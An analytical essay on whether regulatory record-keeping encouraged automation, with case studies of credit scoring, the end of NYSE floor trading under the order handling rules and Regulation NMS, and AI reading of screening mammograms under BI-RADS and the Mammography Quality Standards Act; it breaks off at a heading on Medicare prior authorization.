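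The amendments have opposing effects on automation. They make a complicated model less legally risky to use, because a neutral input is now less likely to bring a claim under the Act unless the lender designed or used it as an intentional proxy. But they also make a validated score less valuable as a legal defence, because lenders no longer need a business justification to answer such claims under Regulation B. The ban on disparate treatment remains, so scores keep their legal advantage over loan officers. Lenders must also still give applicants specific reasons. A separate rule of May 2026, summarized in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, ended the requirement that small-business lenders report their reasons for denial as data. This will make refusals less legible to regulators.

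Machine learning has entered credit scoring, but mostly in decisions that lenders automated long ago. Marketplace reported in 2022 that VantageScore, which the three big bureaus created to compete with FICO, used some machine learning in its latest model, and that FICO was exploring it. Lenders publish little about their own models, so outsiders cannot say with much confidence how many now let AI decide. In 2014, Skanderson and Ritter described some credit card issuers whose systems decided all or nearly all applications, and others whose systems approved the best applications and declined the worst, while staff judged the marginal ones. The first group had already replaced loan officers almost entirely with formulas, without needing what people now call AI.

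## Stock exchanges: trading rules and the decline of floor trading

Fair-lending law only encouraged lenders to use credit scores, but American stock-market regulators pushed much harder for automation. In 1988 they made automatic execution of small orders compulsory on NASDAQ, and in 2005 they adopted a rule that protected a quoted price only if a machine could trade on it immediately. Between those years, they adopted several rules that only made orders and prices easier to see. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled about 70 per cent of its volume in 1990–91 and less than 10 per cent by mid-2007. It is hard to tell how much of that decline the rules caused.

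### Specialists and market makers

The NYSE assigned each stock to one specialist, who stood at a fixed post on the trading floor. The specialist kept the book of limit orders (orders to buy or sell only at a stated price or better) and announced the best current prices. Floor brokers brought customers' orders to the post, where the specialist matched them or, if buyers and sellers didn't balance, traded with the specialist firm's money.

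According to Beunza and Millo's *Blended Automation* (2015), floor intermediaries did more than match buyers with sellers. They interpreted sudden price moves and shunned colleagues who broke the floor's norms. They could also hint at who was selling, which reassured buyers that the seller wasn't acting on bad news.

But specialists could see more than the people they traded against. If an investor leaves an order to buy at $20 and bad news breaks, a floor trader who hears it first can still sell to the investor at $20. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) reviews evidence that floor traders profited from acting after others had committed to a price.

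NASDAQ had no floor. Several dealers, known as market makers, competed in each stock by posting a price at which they would buy (the bid) and a higher one at which they would sell (the ask). They earned their income from the difference, called the spread, and made many of their trades by telephone. In the crash of October 1987, many investors could not get a market maker to answer the phone. Some dealers were swamped and others probably preferred not to buy in a collapsing market, but customers could not tell why their calls went unanswered.

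Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded NASDAQ stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, which kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. Competing dealers were unlikely to all avoid the same fractions by accident, and Hendershott and Moulton cite the work as evidence of collusion. Christie and Schultz could detect the pattern because NASDAQ dealers already posted their quotes in a standard electronic form.

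### Rules for display and rules for speed

After the 1987 crash, NASDAQ's parent association required market makers in its leading stocks to join the Small Order Execution System. A computer filled customers' orders of up to 1,000 shares at the best quoted price, even if the dealer wasn't answering the telephone. The association mandated this automation, so the case provides little evidence about whether record-keeping leads to automation.

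The order handling rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) phased in from January 1997, required dealers and specialists to show the public more of the prices available. A dealer or specialist who held a customer's limit order at a better price than their own quote generally had to display that order publicly. A dealer who offered a better price on a private electronic network had to make that price public too, or use a network that did so. These networks matched orders by computer. Once their prices appeared beside the dealers' prices, investors could compare them, and the networks took a large share of NASDAQ trading over the next few years. The rules helped existing electronic networks compete with dealers by making their prices public, though they didn't require anyone to trade electronically.

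The next measure was a record for regulators. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how a 1996 settlement required the dealers' association to build the Order Audit Trail System, a time-sequenced record of orders and trades in NASDAQ stocks. The system made trading much easier to audit, but there is little sign that anyone used it to build trading software.

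In early 2001 the exchanges finished replacing fractions with decimal prices, which cut the smallest price step to one cent. Around the same time, the SEC began requiring trading venues to publish statistics on how well and how fast they executed orders. Hendershott and Moulton cite a finding that a venue attracts more orders when its reported speed improves. The disclosure rule thus gave slow venues a commercial reason to automate, though it did not require them to.

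Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, added the order protection rule, which forbids "trade-throughs". Orrick's *SEC proposes rescission of Regulation NMS trade-through and locked/crossed market rules* (2026) defines these as trades at a price worse than a protected quotation displayed at another venue. The rule protects a quotation only if the venue displaying it offers automatic execution at that price. An older rule for exchange-listed stocks had also protected manual quotes, so electronic venues sometimes had to wait for a specialist to respond. The new rule let them ignore a specialist's quote unless it could be executed automatically.

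### One order under three sets of rules

Suppose that in 1993 a customer wants to buy 500 shares of a NASDAQ stock that dealers quote at $20 bid and $20¼ ask. The customer offers $20⅛. The dealer can keep this order off the public screen, so a second customer, who wants to sell 500 shares at once, sees a best bid of $20 and receives $10,000. If the first customer then gives up waiting and buys at the asking price, for a total of $10,125, the dealer earns $125 from two customers who wanted opposite sides of the same trade.

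Under the order handling rules, the dealer has to display the $20⅛ bid. The seller can now trade at that price, for a total of $10,062.50, and a person could still have handled every step. Each customer is $62.50 better off, and the dealer earns nothing from the spread.

By late 2007 the stock trades in cents and the customer bids $20.13. The seller's order reaches another venue, where the best bid is $20.10. If a computer can trade on the $20.13 bid at once, the second venue is not allowed to simply fill the order at $20.10. It will usually pass the order on, and the seller receives $10,065. But if $20.13 is only a manual quote, the second venue is allowed to ignore it. If it does, the seller receives $10,050 and the customer gets no shares. A broker acting for that customer would have good reason to avoid a floor with manual quotes.

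### Automating the quote

Decimal prices created more work for the floor. Once prices could differ by a single cent, investors spread their orders over more prices, so fewer shares were available at the best one. In October 2002 the NYSE proposed that specialists publish an additional quote for large trades. But *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) reports that clerks at the specialists' posts were already typing from open to close and barely keeping up. To free them for the new quote, the exchange let software publish the best bid and ask whenever the order book changed. The large-trade quote failed, and the NYSE dropped it in 2005 but kept the software.

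The exchange introduced automated quoting for six stocks on 29 January 2003, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on 27 May. The staggered dates let Hendershott and colleagues compare stocks that had the software with stocks that did not yet have it, which removes the effects of market-wide changes. Their sample covers 1,082 stocks over eight months.

They could not see directly which orders came from algorithms, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to the value of trading. Messages rose by about 50 per cent in the most active stocks as the software arrived. This increase matters more for the question of legibility than the paper's better-known results on trading costs. With a faster public quote, outside programs had earlier information about what they could trade and at what price, and they responded by trading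 more, or at least by sending and cancelling more orders.

The cost results use the effective half-spread:

effective half-spread = |P − M| ÷ M.

P is the price of the trade and M is the midpoint between the best bid and ask. A buyer who pays $50.02 when the midpoint is $50.00 pays a half-spread of 0.04 per cent, or four basis points. In the largest stocks, this cost fell by 0.17 basis points after the change. The quoted half-spread, which is half the gap between the advertised bid and ask, fell by 0.50 basis points, or a quarter of a cent on a $50 share. To test whether algorithms caused the savings, Hendershott and colleagues estimated how much the software raised algorithmic trading in each stock, then related that increase to the spread. They found reliable savings in larger stocks and no significant effect in smaller ones.

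The method assumes that automated quotes lowered trading costs only by encouraging algorithmic trading, but human traders may also have benefited from more up-to-date prices. The NYSE tended to start with active stocks whose specialists liked new technology, though the early stocks did not differ noticeably in other ways. The study doesn't test whether a regulator caused the automation. The exchange chose the software itself, after a pricing rule had made quoting by hand harder.

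Specialists still executed most trades by hand, and the NYSE's market share stayed at about 80 per cent. The software replaced the typing of quotes, which is almost entirely routine work.

### Automating the trade

The NYSE's Hybrid Market, introduced between October 2006 and January 2007, automated more of the specialist's job. Automatic execution had existed since 2000, but only for limit orders of up to 1,099 shares that carried a special code, and each customer had to wait 30 seconds between uses. Hybrid raised the limit to a million shares, dropped the wait and made automatic execution the default. Specialists could now trade through their own algorithms, under rules meant to reproduce what they had been allowed to do by hand. They still ran the opening and closing auctions manually, and sharp price moves switched a stock back to the floor auction.

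According to Hendershott and Moulton, the exchange gave three reasons for Hybrid: customers wanted a choice between speed and a possibly better price in the auction, rising volume would be easier to handle electronically, and the order protection rule would cover only fast markets. The third reason is unusually direct evidence that a regulation hastened automation, though the exchange had a strong incentive to cite it alongside the commercial ones.

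To measure the effects, Hendershott and Moulton paired 500 NYSE stocks with 500 NASDAQ stocks of similar size and price. They compared the change in each NYSE stock with the change in its partner, so that market-wide shifts would cancel out. From the month before a stock joined Hybrid to the month after, the floor's share of its trading fell from about 15 to 11 per cent. Specialists' share fell from 6.8 to 4.5 per cent, and floor brokers' share fell from 8.5 to 6.7 per cent.

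Trading became faster but costlier. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) reports that a market order took ten seconds to execute before Hybrid and less than one second after. In all but the smallest fifth of stocks, effective spreads, measured as the full spread rather than half of it, rose by 0.53 basis points from an average of 5.56. The 2007 draft also found larger price swings within five-minute periods, while the published paper concludes that prices became more efficient. The increase in cost is therefore the safer finding.

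Part of the explanation may be that floor traders stopped cooperating. Trades between people on the floor moved the price less than purely electronic trades did before Hybrid, and more afterward. The earlier pattern suggests that traders who met every day avoided exploiting one another. A programmer could learn from a rulebook when a specialist was allowed to trade, but the rulebook could hardly provide the reputations that kept traders from exploiting one another.

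This also helps reconcile the two studies. Automated quoting gave outsiders better information and left the specialist in place, while Hybrid made it harder for people on the floor to take part in trades.

### How much of the decline the rules explain

Hendershott and Moulton bring together estimates of how much NYSE volume still passed through the floor:

| Period | Floor's share of volume | Changes at or before that time |
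|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 70 per cent | Electronic delivery of orders to the floor, since 1976 |
| 1997 | 55 per cent | Order handling rules |
| 1999 | about 50 per cent | |
| June 2006 | slightly above 20 per cent | Decimal prices, published order book, automated quotes |
| Mid-2007 | below 10 per cent | Hybrid Market |

Most of the fall in floor trading volume came before Hybrid. It became noticeable in 2002, around the time the NYSE began selling outsiders a view of its order book through OpenBook. The timing suggests that visibility helped electronic trading, but OpenBook was a commercial product, not an oversight mandate. Staffing figures are much less complete than volume figures. When Hybrid arrived, firms cut floor traders and the exchange closed parts of the floor, but the fall in volume doesn't show exactly how many jobs were lost.

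The NYSE's floor lost volume before the exchange lost market share. The exchange handled about 79 per cent of trading in its own listed stocks in January 2005 and 25 per cent in October 2009, according to the SEC's 2010 review of market structure. Beunza and Millo describe Hybrid as a largely unsuccessful response to a "regulatory mandate to automate", and say that market share stabilized after a second redesign in 2008. That redesign turned specialists into "designated market makers", who could no longer see incoming orders in advance but still had a duty to support trading.

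Cheaper computing explains much of this. It made electronic networks possible and let brokers use programs instead of floor traders to buy a pension fund's shares a few at a time. But computers were getting cheaper for everyone, so this doesn't explain why the NYSE kept a busy floor after London and Paris had closed theirs. Those closures show that an exchange could automate without Regulation NMS, but regulation may still have mattered, since London's 1986 reforms followed a government competition case against the exchange.

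Competition from electronic venues also mattered, but American rules affected its strength. The networks gained share quickly in NASDAQ stocks after the order handling rules. In NYSE stocks, where the older rule still protected manual quotes, the exchange kept about four-fifths of trading until the middle of the next decade. The NYSE also benefited because traders prefer to trade where others already do, so the rules alone may not explain the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the older investor-protection rule helped preserve the floor and that its replacement contributed to the floor's decline.

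American stock trading would very likely have become electronic under any plausible set of rules. The order protection rule probably led the NYSE to take its last large step toward electronic trading sooner, but it did so by penalizing slow quotes. The evidence that visibility alone led to automation is weaker and comes mostly from the networks' gains after 1997 and the jump in messages in 2003.

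### Automated trading and the demand for records

Automation also made markets harder to oversee. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Beunza and Millo report that exchanges without floors cancelled more than 15,000 trades, while the NYSE floor cancelled none. They credit the people on the floor, who could recognize an absurd price and slow trading down. The comparison may overstate the NYSE's advantage, because orders could go to other venues while it paused and execute at bad prices there.

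Twenty days later the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail covering all American stock and options markets. Such a proposal takes longer than twenty days to prepare, so the crash cannot have been its only cause. The SEC said that trading had become fast, electronic and widely dispersed, and that regulators had to piece together incompatible records from many sources. It adopted the requirement as Rule 613 in 2012.

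When regulators requested trading data from brokers in the past, they received records of completed trades only. That was tolerable when most orders led to trades, but a NASDAQ executive quoted by Hendershott and colleagues said that the ratio of orders to trades had risen from one-to-one to as much as fifty-to-one. Regulators also need records of cancelled orders to detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders only to mislead others and then cancels them. The audit trail gives each order an identifier at every broker and exchange it passes through, and links these identifiers into one history from the first instruction to the trade or cancellation.

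In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to collect about 14.6 trillion records a year and cost about $56 million a year to run. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and its operators first budgeted $248 million for 2025. Nobody can read that many records without software, so automating trading has also meant automating much of its supervision.

This system does not easily capture the orders of the few people who still trade by voice. Spoken orders and quotes on exchange floors are exempt from reporting until July 2030. Some cost estimates assumed that every floor participant would have to hire a full-time employee to report what was said. The SEC thought there were cheaper ways, since floor traders already carry electronic devices, and it has asked whether AI could monitor the speech instead. A duty to record speech raises h, the human cost per case in the cost condition,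 while a trading program creates its own record as it works.

### The rules in late 2026

The SEC has proposed to change the audit trail and abolish the order protection rule, but both remain in force. On 20 November 2026 it proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the audit trail itself, with money from Congress instead of industry fees. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that brokers and exchanges would still submit substantially the same information. The SEC had removed customers' names and other personal details earlier in the year.

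The proposal would also require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, but would allow one second for clocks used only for manual orders (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The SEC's chairman, Atkins, wrote in an August letter that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

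The SEC proposed to abolish the order protection rule on 11 June 2026, and comments closed on 17 August. Atkins had voted against the rule two decades earlier. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the SEC believes that markets are now automated and connected enough to work without the rule. Repeal would remove the penalty on manual quotes, but an exchange that went back to them would still lose orders to faster competitors.

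## Breast screening: standard reports and AI readers

Since April 1999, American clinics have had to end every mammogram report with one of a few standard conclusions, and they must also compare those conclusions with later biopsies. These records have not been enough to bring automation to the United States, where the law still requires a physician to interpret every mammogram. The first certificate for software that reports screening mammograms with no radiologist looking at them came from Europe, in September 2026.

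### Vague reports and standard conclusions

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening means giving one to women who have no symptoms. The American Cancer Society began recommending yearly screening in 1985. Merjane, Perin and colleagues (2024) recount in *Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS®)* that as clinics took more mammograms, it became evident that radiation doses and image quality varied and that reports followed no common form. Ojeda-Fournier and Nguyen (2009) add in *How to improve your breast cancer program* that many reports were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. A radiologist might write "scattered nodularity, clinical correlation advised" and leave the woman's doctor to guess whether she needed a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue. Because such a report contained no clear prediction, nobody could easily check afterwards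 whether the radiologist had been right.

In 1986 the American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, convened a committee to design a voluntary accreditation programme. The College then worked with federal agencies and other medical associations on a common reporting scheme, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), whose first edition appeared in 1993. It contains a vocabulary, a report format and instructions for auditing results. A mass, for example, has a shape such as oval or irregular, and a margin such as circumscribed (sharply defined) or spiculated (with spikes radiating from it). Each report ends with a category, which the second edition numbered from 0 to 5. A later edition added category 6. Ojeda-Fournier and Nguyen give these meanings:

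| Category | Conclusion | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | not yet judged | more images, or older ones to compare |
| 1 | Negative | no sign of cancer | next routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | no sign of cancer | next routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | below 2 per cent | another look within a year |
| 4 | Suspicious | between categories 3 and 5 | tissue or fluid sample |
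| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | above 95 per cent | biopsy |
| 6 | Known cancer | already proven | treatment |

Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in October 1992, mostly because of concerns about the images. Surveys summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Mammography Quality Standards Act* had found that image quality and radiation dose varied widely between sites. The Act made accreditation and inspection compulsory, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published detailed rules in 1997. Since April 1999, every report has had to include a final category. The Netherlands has had a similar law since 2000 (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026, *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*). The American rule requires a report to give the category's name, such as "Suspicious", but not its number, "4".

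The law therefore mandated a scheme that the profession had largely devised itself, much as Porter's accountants set up their own standards board while a regulator watched. Radiologists would probably have standardized their reports to some extent without Congress. But the effort was never entirely private, because someone from the FDA sat on the College's committee from 1986.

BI-RADS standardized radiologists' conclusions much more than how they read the images. It gives them a term for a spiculated margin, but not a way to recognize one among overlapping grey shadows. Kaplan and Aydemir report that readers using the 2013 edition agreed only moderately about the more complex shapes. A programmer could have learned from the manual what the software had to output, but would still have had to work out how to get that from the image.

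### What the medical audit counts

The Act's rules also require a medical audit, which links each radiologist's conclusions to patients' outcomes. A clinic must follow up every positive mammogram and compare the pathologist's result with the radiologist's report. The current rules (Federal Register, 2023) require the clinic to calculate three figures for each radiologist and for the clinic as a whole.

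Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women and asks 1,000 of them back for more images. After those images, radiologists classify 150 cases as "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy", and 50 of those women are diagnosed with cancer within a year. The recall rate is 10 per cent, the cancer detection rate is 5 per 1,000, and the positive predictive value (the share of those 150 cases that turn out to be cancer) is 33 per cent.

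If radiologists told ten other women that their scans were normal, and these women learned within the year that they had cancer, none of the three figures would change. The clinic must review the earlier images if it hears about such a case, but it has no duty to search for cases that another hospital diagnosed. Merjane and colleagues note that in 2005 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, judged the audit inadequate for measuring or improving interpretation and recommended a compulsory, expanded one.

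The clinic must keep the images for at least five years, or ten if the woman doesn't return, but it only has to keep the audit data until the next annual inspection after it analyses them. That is long enough for an inspector, but a developer who wants to use the images six years later may find them without the table recording which ones showed cancer.

### How a biopsy result becomes a training label

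A developer who has both the pictures and the outcomes can turn each examination into a training example. The developer takes the screening images, removes the woman's name, and attaches a label of 1 for cancer or 0 for no cancer. The label can come from the radiologist's conclusion or from the outcome, and these four invented cases show the difference:

| Woman | Radiologist's conclusion | What happened later | Label from the radiologist | Label from the outcome |
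|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suspicious | biopsy found cancer | 1 | 1 |
| B | Suspicious | biopsy found no cancer | 1 | 0 |
| C | Negative | cancer diagnosed ten months later | 0 | 1 |
| D | Negative | still healthy after two years | 0 | 0 |

During training, the software looks at the images and outputs a probability of cancer, p. A formula then measures how far this was from the label, y:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

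The training program adjusts the software to reduce the average loss. Suppose the software gives woman C a probability of 0.2. With the outcome label, the loss is 1.61, and the adjustment raises the software's estimate for images like hers. With the radiologist's label, the loss is 0.22, and the adjustment lowers the estimate further, so the software learns to repeat the radiologist's mistake.

Woman C's case is therefore very useful to a developer, but it is also the one the American audit is most likely to miss. If another hospital diagnosed her, her file at the screening clinic looks just like woman D's. A screening programme that can match its records to a cancer registry will find her case.

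Companies publish little about their training data, so it is hard to establish which AI systems learned from the records of audited screening programmes. Developers used such records in at least three cases. In 2020 Google Health described a system trained partly on mammograms from Britain's national screening programme. In 2022 researchers at Vara, a Berlin company, described one developed on examinations from the German programme. Entrants in the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, an open competition, trained and tested software on about 144,000 American examinations, labelled by whether the patient was diagnosed with cancer within a year.

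The evidence is thinner for Transpara, the software in the largest trial so far. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier scans of 429 women in southern Sweden who had interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screenings. The team included a scientist from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. The study shows that developers tested the software on linked screening records, but it doesn't show whether they trained it on them.

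So in at least some cases, software did use records that oversight had produced. But those records were valuable because they linked images to later diagnoses, and developers did not need the standard wording that American regulators had made compulsory.

### Why early detection software disappointed

American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection in the 2000s, several years after standard reports became compulsory. This software marked areas for a radiologist to look at again but did not judge how suspicious they were. Vara, which sells a later kind of software, says the recurring problem was too many false alarms. Vara has a commercial interest in this view, but a comparison of more than 600,000 American digital mammograms, published in 2015, found that the older software did not make radiologists more accurate.

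False alarms are a serious problem in screening because so few examinations show cancer. If software puts two false marks on each examination, a radiologist who reads 1,000 examinations must dismiss 2,000 marks to find perhaps five cancers. A radiologist who dismisses that many false marks may well dismiss a correct one too.

Better reports could not have fixed this. Developers of the time mostly chose by hand which features the software should measure, such as the brightness of a spot or the number of spikes around it. A file marked "Suspicious" with a biopsy result could show that the software was wrong, but not which feature it had failed to measure. Methods that learn their own features from large numbers of labelled images became practical only in the 2010s. Many early archives were also on film, which developers would have had to scan sheet by sheet.

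### What the Swedish and Spanish trials found

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. A radiologist therefore still read every scan. The software advised on each case and determined only how many radiologists would read it.

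Screen reading fell by 44 per cent in the AI group. Radiologists in that group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading, and false positives did not rise significantly.

The main result, published in January 2026, was the rate of interval cancers, because these include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio is 0.88, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore consistent with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. AI passed that test, but the trial did not show that it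 reduces interval cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), called the 12 per cent reduction clinically relevant. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* noted that it was not statistically significant.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, did rise significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Most of that rise came from finding more cancers at screening. If detection had stayed at 5.0 per 1,000 while interval cancers fell to 1.55, sensitivity would have reached only about 76 per cent. Some extra detections in any screening programme are cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The European panel thought this was unlikely to explain most of the extra detections in MASAI, which were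 small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Because MASAI assigned women at random and followed them for two years, it can compare what each way of reading mammograms missed. It can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. Miranda Gómez also pointed out that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

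In the Spanish AITIC trial of 31,301 women, the AI method cut the reading workload by 63.6 per cent. Giving every scan one reader instead of two would cut it by half, so a larger reduction means that some scans had no human reader. The trial compared the AI method with standard double reading on the same women's scans. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, and the trial did not show that the AI method was non-inferior on recalls. In a programme that normally recalls 500 of every 10,000 women, these changes would mean about 74 more recalls and ten more cancers found. The extra recalls would cause considerable worry and require appointments and further images, which would offset some of the reduction in work.

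Comparing both methods on the same scans removes differences between groups of women, which makes it easier to detect a difference in readings. But doctors can follow up a cancer that either method finds, so this design can't show how many interval cancers would have appeared if the programme had relied on AI alone to clear the low-risk scans. A programme would most want to know that number before leaving those scans unread.

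Other studies tested AI in different roles. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists and cancer detection was no worse. AI-STREAM took place in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, and radiologists found 13.8 per cent more cancers when AI assisted them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, calculates a combined figure for these two studies and MASAI but advises readers not to use it.

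### Scans that no radiologist reads

Vara received a European certificate in October 2025 for software that acts as an independent second reader. On 2 September 2026 it announced another certificate, which allows its software to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. This is substitution in the strict sense, because the software alone decides those cases. At least one radiologist must read every other scan. The newer certificate covers only organized screening, not women with symptoms.

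Vara attributes the certificate largely to its monitoring system, which tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures leave set limits. The American medical audit also includes the two rates. Measures designed for supervising radiologists can thus be used to supervise the software that replaces them, but they are still poor at revealing missed cancers. At a site that screens 30,000 women a year and finds 200 cancers, the annual total typically varies by about 14 through chance alone. If the software wrongly cleared ten women with cancer, the fall in detection would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Interval cancers would reveal the problem more directly, but only after a year or two.

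The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* found a gap in the published evidence. PRAIM, the main study behind the certificate, tested AI as a support for double reading, not for clearing scans that no radiologist had read. It covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites, and the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so they may have used it more on some kinds of scan than on others. The AITIC study tested a use closer to the newly certified one, but recalls rose with AI.

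A certificate allows a device to be sold but doesn't oblige any programme to buy it. Whether programmes may leave scans unread depends on national guidelines, and Vara itself does not expect programmes to switch immediately. No national programme appears to have done so by early December 2026. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of such devices from August 2028.

### The American physician requirement

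An American clinic could not use the software in this way even if the FDA cleared it. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* directs the government to require that a certified physician interpret mammograms and that the interpreting physician sign the report. Both requirements come from the Mammography Quality Standards Act, the same law that gave developers standard records, and they prevent developers from removing the human reader. They were still in force in early December 2026, and removing them would take an act of Congress.

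The requirement matters more in the United States because one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram there. Applying the trials' savings to 100,000 examinations shows why:

| Arrangement | Human readings per 100,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists, as in much of Europe | 200,000 |
| MASAI's saving of 44 per cent | about 112,000 |
| One radiologist, as in the United States | 100,000 |
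| AITIC's saving of 63.6 per cent | about 73,000 |

Even with AI, the Swedish programme used more readings per woman than an ordinary American clinic. American law requires a physician's reading, so in the cost condition the cost of checking, v, is at least the cost of one reading. That is about equal to the human cost, h, so AI saves almost no labour, however cheap it becomes. It might shorten each reading or find more cancers, as it did in South Korea, but neither benefit requires removing the radiologist.

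In 2018 the American regulator, the FDA, authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with no clinician interpreting the result. It has been more cautious about loosening control of radiology software. In April 2026 it refused to exempt some detection and triage products from review before sale, citing variable performance and the limits of monitoring them afterwards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The American College of Radiology (2026) had told the agency that such devices should augment expert judgement, not replace it. The College represents more than 40,000 physicians and physicists whose work is at stake, but it may still be right about patient safety.

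### Shortages, second readers and chest X-rays

A shortage of breast radiologists and the move from film to digital images explain Europe's interest in AI readers more simply than good records do. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that the shortage will get worse as programmes extend screening to younger and older women. A programme that can't hire enough readers will consider AI even if it isn't cheap. Hospitals would have switched to digital images without any audit, and software can process those images directly.

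Double reading is probably the main reason European programmes could automate some of the work. They had added a second reading to catch what the first radiologist missed. Using AI for some of these readings could save a lot of work while at least one person still looked at every scan, which is much easier to defend than having no one look at it. So oversight did contribute to automation here, but mainly by creating extra routine work, and AI took over part of the checking before anyone licensed it to clear scans alone.

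Chest X-rays are a useful comparison because no law made radiologists choose from a few standard conclusions, and they have mostly described the images in free text. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released more than 100,000 chest images with labels that software had extracted from these written reports. The labels contained errors, but researchers trained many systems on them. The Verge Today reports that a European certificate allows ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, to send out reports on healthy chest X-rays by itself. ChestLink had its certificate by 2022, four years before Vara could do the same for mammograms.

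Chest X-rays show that developers could build a system to clear normal scans without standardized reports. Breast screening might still have automated even later without its records, because mammograms are harder to read than many other X-rays and a missed cancer can be fatal. The records more clearly helped researchers test AI. Because outcomes were traceable, Swedish researchers could count interval cancers in both groups. Without that count, they would have known that AI saved work and found more cancers, but not whether it also missed more.

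## Health insurance: coverage criteria and automated review

In January 2026, Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began a six-state trial in which private companies use AI to help decide whether it will pay for certain treatments. Officials chose only treatments that already had written, public coverage criteria, which suggests that such criteria make review easier to automate. But Medicare had published such criteria for decades and reviewed few claims against them. Private insurers, which keep much of what they save by refusing care, reviewed far more claims using the same codes.

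Health insurance review is itself a form of oversight, because an insurer's reviewers check whether the treatment a doctor ordered was necessary. Software takes over this checking from the reviewers, and regulators then have to supervise it.

### How insurers came to check doctors

The 1965 law that created Medicare barred payment for care that was not "reasonable and necessary", but insurers at the time mostly let doctors decide which care qualified. Doctors also earned a fee for each service. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026) criticizes Medicare's new trial but acknowledges the usual argument for it, that such fees can encourage doctors to order too much care.

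Insurers first needed to know what they were paying for. A procedure code records what the doctor did, and a diagnosis code records why. The American Medical Association published its first procedure codes in 1966, and Medicare required them on doctors' claims from the 1980s. Congress added a requirement for diagnosis codes in 1989, and federal rules later made both sets standard for electronic claims to all insurers. With codes, an insurer could set uniform prices, spot duplicate bills and question a procedure that didn't fit the diagnosis.

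Written criteria for medical necessity were meant to control differences in judgement among doctors and insurers' reviewers. Private insurers could buy them from specialist companies from the 1970s. Medicare publishes its own criteria. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes these as national and local "coverage determinations" in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The regional contractors that process Medicare's claims can check them against these criteria before paying, but do so for only a small percentage of claims.

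Prior authorization means that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. It controls spending in advance, and private insurers used it widely for hospital admissions in the 1980s. It is now routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. Those plans decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023, while traditional Medicare handled fewer than 400,000 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

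### One request from submission to decision

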